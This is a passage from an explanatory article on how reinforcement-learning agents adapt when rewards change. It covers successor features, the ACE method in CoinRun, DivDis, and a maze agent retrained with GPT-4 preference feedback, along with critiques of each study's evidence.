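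The agent also needs a policy that leads to B. An agent that has perfectly learned to reach A avoids B, because touching B would end the episode without a reward. For this policy, the B entry of ψ is 0 for every action except a step directly onto B. Under the new weights, the agent therefore estimates the value of every action as 0 until it happens to stand next to B.

An agent can solve this problem by learning policies for several goals and combining them. In each situation, it calculates the value of every action under each policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. Suppose B is three moves away, and the agent also has a policy for reaching B. The first move of that policy has ψ = (0, 0.90), so its value under the new weights is 0.90, and the agent goes to B without further training.

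Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as each of the policies it draws on, apart from an allowance for errors in the estimates. A second theorem limits its shortfall from the best possible return. With exact estimates, the shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × ‖w − w_j‖

where φ_max is the greatest length that φ can have and w_j is the closest set of weights for which the agent has learned an optimal policy. On the grid, an agent that has learned only about A gets a limit of 40 × 1 × 1.41, or about 57. No return on the grid exceeds 1, so this guarantees nothing. Once the agent has learned a policy for B, the limit is zero.

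### What happened when the rewards changed

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a building with four rooms and three classes of object. The agent had to pick up good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers started a new task by drawing a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, for 250 tasks in a row. The method earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method that reused old policies. That earlier method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action.

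The agent also did well when it learned its features from the first 20 tasks instead of being given φ by the researchers. But in those tasks each class had its own randomly drawn reward, so every class affected the agent's reward to some degree. Training with a reward on only one class would have given the agent no such information about the others.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four target positions, and its performance on eight other targets improved during this training. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, and the agent received a w that identified the current one. The designer had therefore already told the agent which positions could matter, so the result doesn't show adaptation to goals that nobody had planned for. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the method assumes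 φ can represent the new reward exactly.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) relaxed this assumption and proved an upper bound on the loss that grows with the gap between the new reward and the closest reward that φ can represent. The bound still guarantees nothing useful for an object that φ leaves out. If B gives a reward of 1 and φ records only A, the bound on the grid is 40.

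Their agent explored a 3D room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and its only input was a first-person camera image. The researchers trained it on tasks that each rewarded one type of object, and used those rewards as the features. They then gave it new combinations of rewards, including negative rewards. It performed well almost immediately because it only had to learn four weights. Agents that had to learn a new policy took much longer, although they eventually matched or overtook it on some tasks. A version that also learned a specialised policy for each new task did best on almost all of them.

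Another experiment used a set of training tasks in which the third and fourth types of object always had the same reward as each other. The resulting features can't represent a later task where one of these types is good and the other is bad. This limitation reduced performance in some tasks but generally had little effect. However, the agent could still earn rewards from the first two types, so its total score may understate how badly it handled the other two.

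Barreto and colleagues warn against training only with penalties. If each task had penalised one type of object instead of rewarding it, the features would have covered the same set of rewards. But standing still would have been optimal in every task, so the agent would have had no useful policies to combine when an object became valuable. Learning to avoid B is therefore not enough to prepare an agent for a reward on B.

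### Asking which goal the designer meant

If the designer can't provide rewards in unfamiliar levels, an agent might still identify where its training was ambiguous and ask about it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *CoinRun* with an algorithm called ACE. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

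ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The researchers propose showing a person one typical image for each hypothesis and asking which is correct. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

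| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one bit of feedback | 71.70% |

These figures come from 50,000 levels. The ACE agent beat the simple rule by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by 3.6, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as more than a four-fold improvement. That description is generous, since the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. But its behaviour did change as intended. In a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

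The additional 100,000 steps were only 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million. If the ACE agent started from a similarly trained network, this suggests that it can learn to pursue the coin with very little tuning, which supports describing the original failure as goal misgeneralisation. But the standard agent had no additional practice in the new levels, so familiarity with them could explain some of the difference. ACE is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it arrived at the two hypotheses.

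DivDis is a published method for image and text classifiers that works on similar lines. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several sets of outputs. All of them must fit the training labels, but the training also encourages them to make different predictions on new, unlabelled examples. A few labels then show which set to keep. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives the number of randomly chosen labels needed to pick the best of N hypotheses with probability at least 1 − δ:

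m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best hypothesis and the next best. With Δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 36 labels for two hypotheses and 67 for 100. Choosing between hypotheses therefore takes few labels if one of them is clearly right. ACE needs even less feedback because it shows a person images selected to reveal how the hypotheses differ.

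The harder part is generating the right hypothesis. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that this depends on both the learning algorithm and the unlabelled examples. Using the second-best algorithm reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on standard image tests, and adding more hypotheses did not solve the problem. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the CoinRun work, addresses cases where two features always occur together in training. Its method learns several concepts that all fit the training data but disagree on some new examples.

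On the grid, such a method could distinguish "touch A" from "touch whichever object is not B" if it had pictures containing a third object. It would not help if the reward moved to B, because every hypothesis has to fit the training data. Touching B was never rewarded in that data, so "touch B" would be excluded.

### A maze agent corrected by a language model

A language model can also supply the feedback. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. After 50 million steps, they gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 of the mouse's routes and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80% of their queries, the response included the possibility that the mouse could confuse the cheese with the cheese's location.

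The researchers then put the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and collected 158 routes. They formed 1,800 pairs and asked GPT-4 which route in each pair was better. The model favoured whichever route came second, choosing it 56% of the time, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. From these answers, they trained a reward model, which assumes that

probability of preferring route 1 = σ(S₁ − S₂)

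where S₁ and S₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two routes. Finally, they trained the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, with this learned reward in place of the real one.

They tested ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear during training. The learned reward improved performance with randomly placed cheese for seven of them and made no difference for the other three. The improvement was greatest at size 4. The learned reward did not help at size 1 because the cheese was always in the corner during training, so even a perfect reward could not have distinguished going to the cheese from going to the corner. When the researchers used an equal mixture of the learned and original rewards, the benefit disappeared for regions smaller than size 4.

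GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 examples, although it solved only 10% of mazes itself. The researchers regard this as a promising sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do. But half of the example routes reached the cheese, so guessing would have scored 50%. A short program could have checked every route perfectly by comparing its last square with the position of the cheese. The prompts also stated that the goal was to reach the cheese, so GPT-4 did not have to infer what the researchers wanted. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023, its results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

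The experiment assumes that the designer can run the agent in varied mazes but can't obtain the real reward there. If the real reward is available, training in those mazes directly is simpler. The method would be more useful for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a program to score it, but the language model's mistakes would also be harder to detect in those tasks.

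### The price of keeping track of everything

All these methods require extra computation, even if the expected change never happens. In the corner and dish games, regret-based training took about 80 minutes per agent on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because the adversary has to run the agent in many levels to estimate its regret. The successor-feature agent in the 3D room needed hundreds of millions of training steps before it could adapt almost instantly.

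The agent also needs more estimates and more training as the number of object types grows. In the 3D room, it learned one policy for each of the four types and estimated how each policy would score under each of the four rewards, making 16 sets of estimates. With ten types, it would need 100. If training were divided equally between ten goals, each would get a tenth of the episodes, although skills such as getting round walls carry over from one goal to another.

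Tracking more objects also takes up some of the network's capacity. In a complex scene, this can hurt performance on the original task, as it did when Dreamer used up its capacity on videos of traffic.

Designers therefore have to choose which objects to include, and how much they must guess depends on the method. Goal-conditioned training needs a list of possible goals. Successor features need φ to include events that can express the new reward, and they also need policies that bring those events about. Minimax regret needs only a description of what can vary between levels, but it doesn't prepare the agent for a new reward. An agent that asks an expert for help needs no list, but it has to recognise when to ask, and the CoinRun agents usually asked too late.

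If the designer will notice a reward change quickly and can retrain the agent in a simulator, letting the agent ignore B until then may take less work than preparing it in advance. Preparation is more useful if mistakes are serious or permanent, as they were for the agent that cut down its last tree. In that case, it makes sense to start with objects that could become dangerous or valuable, and to have the agent practice both approaching and avoiding them.
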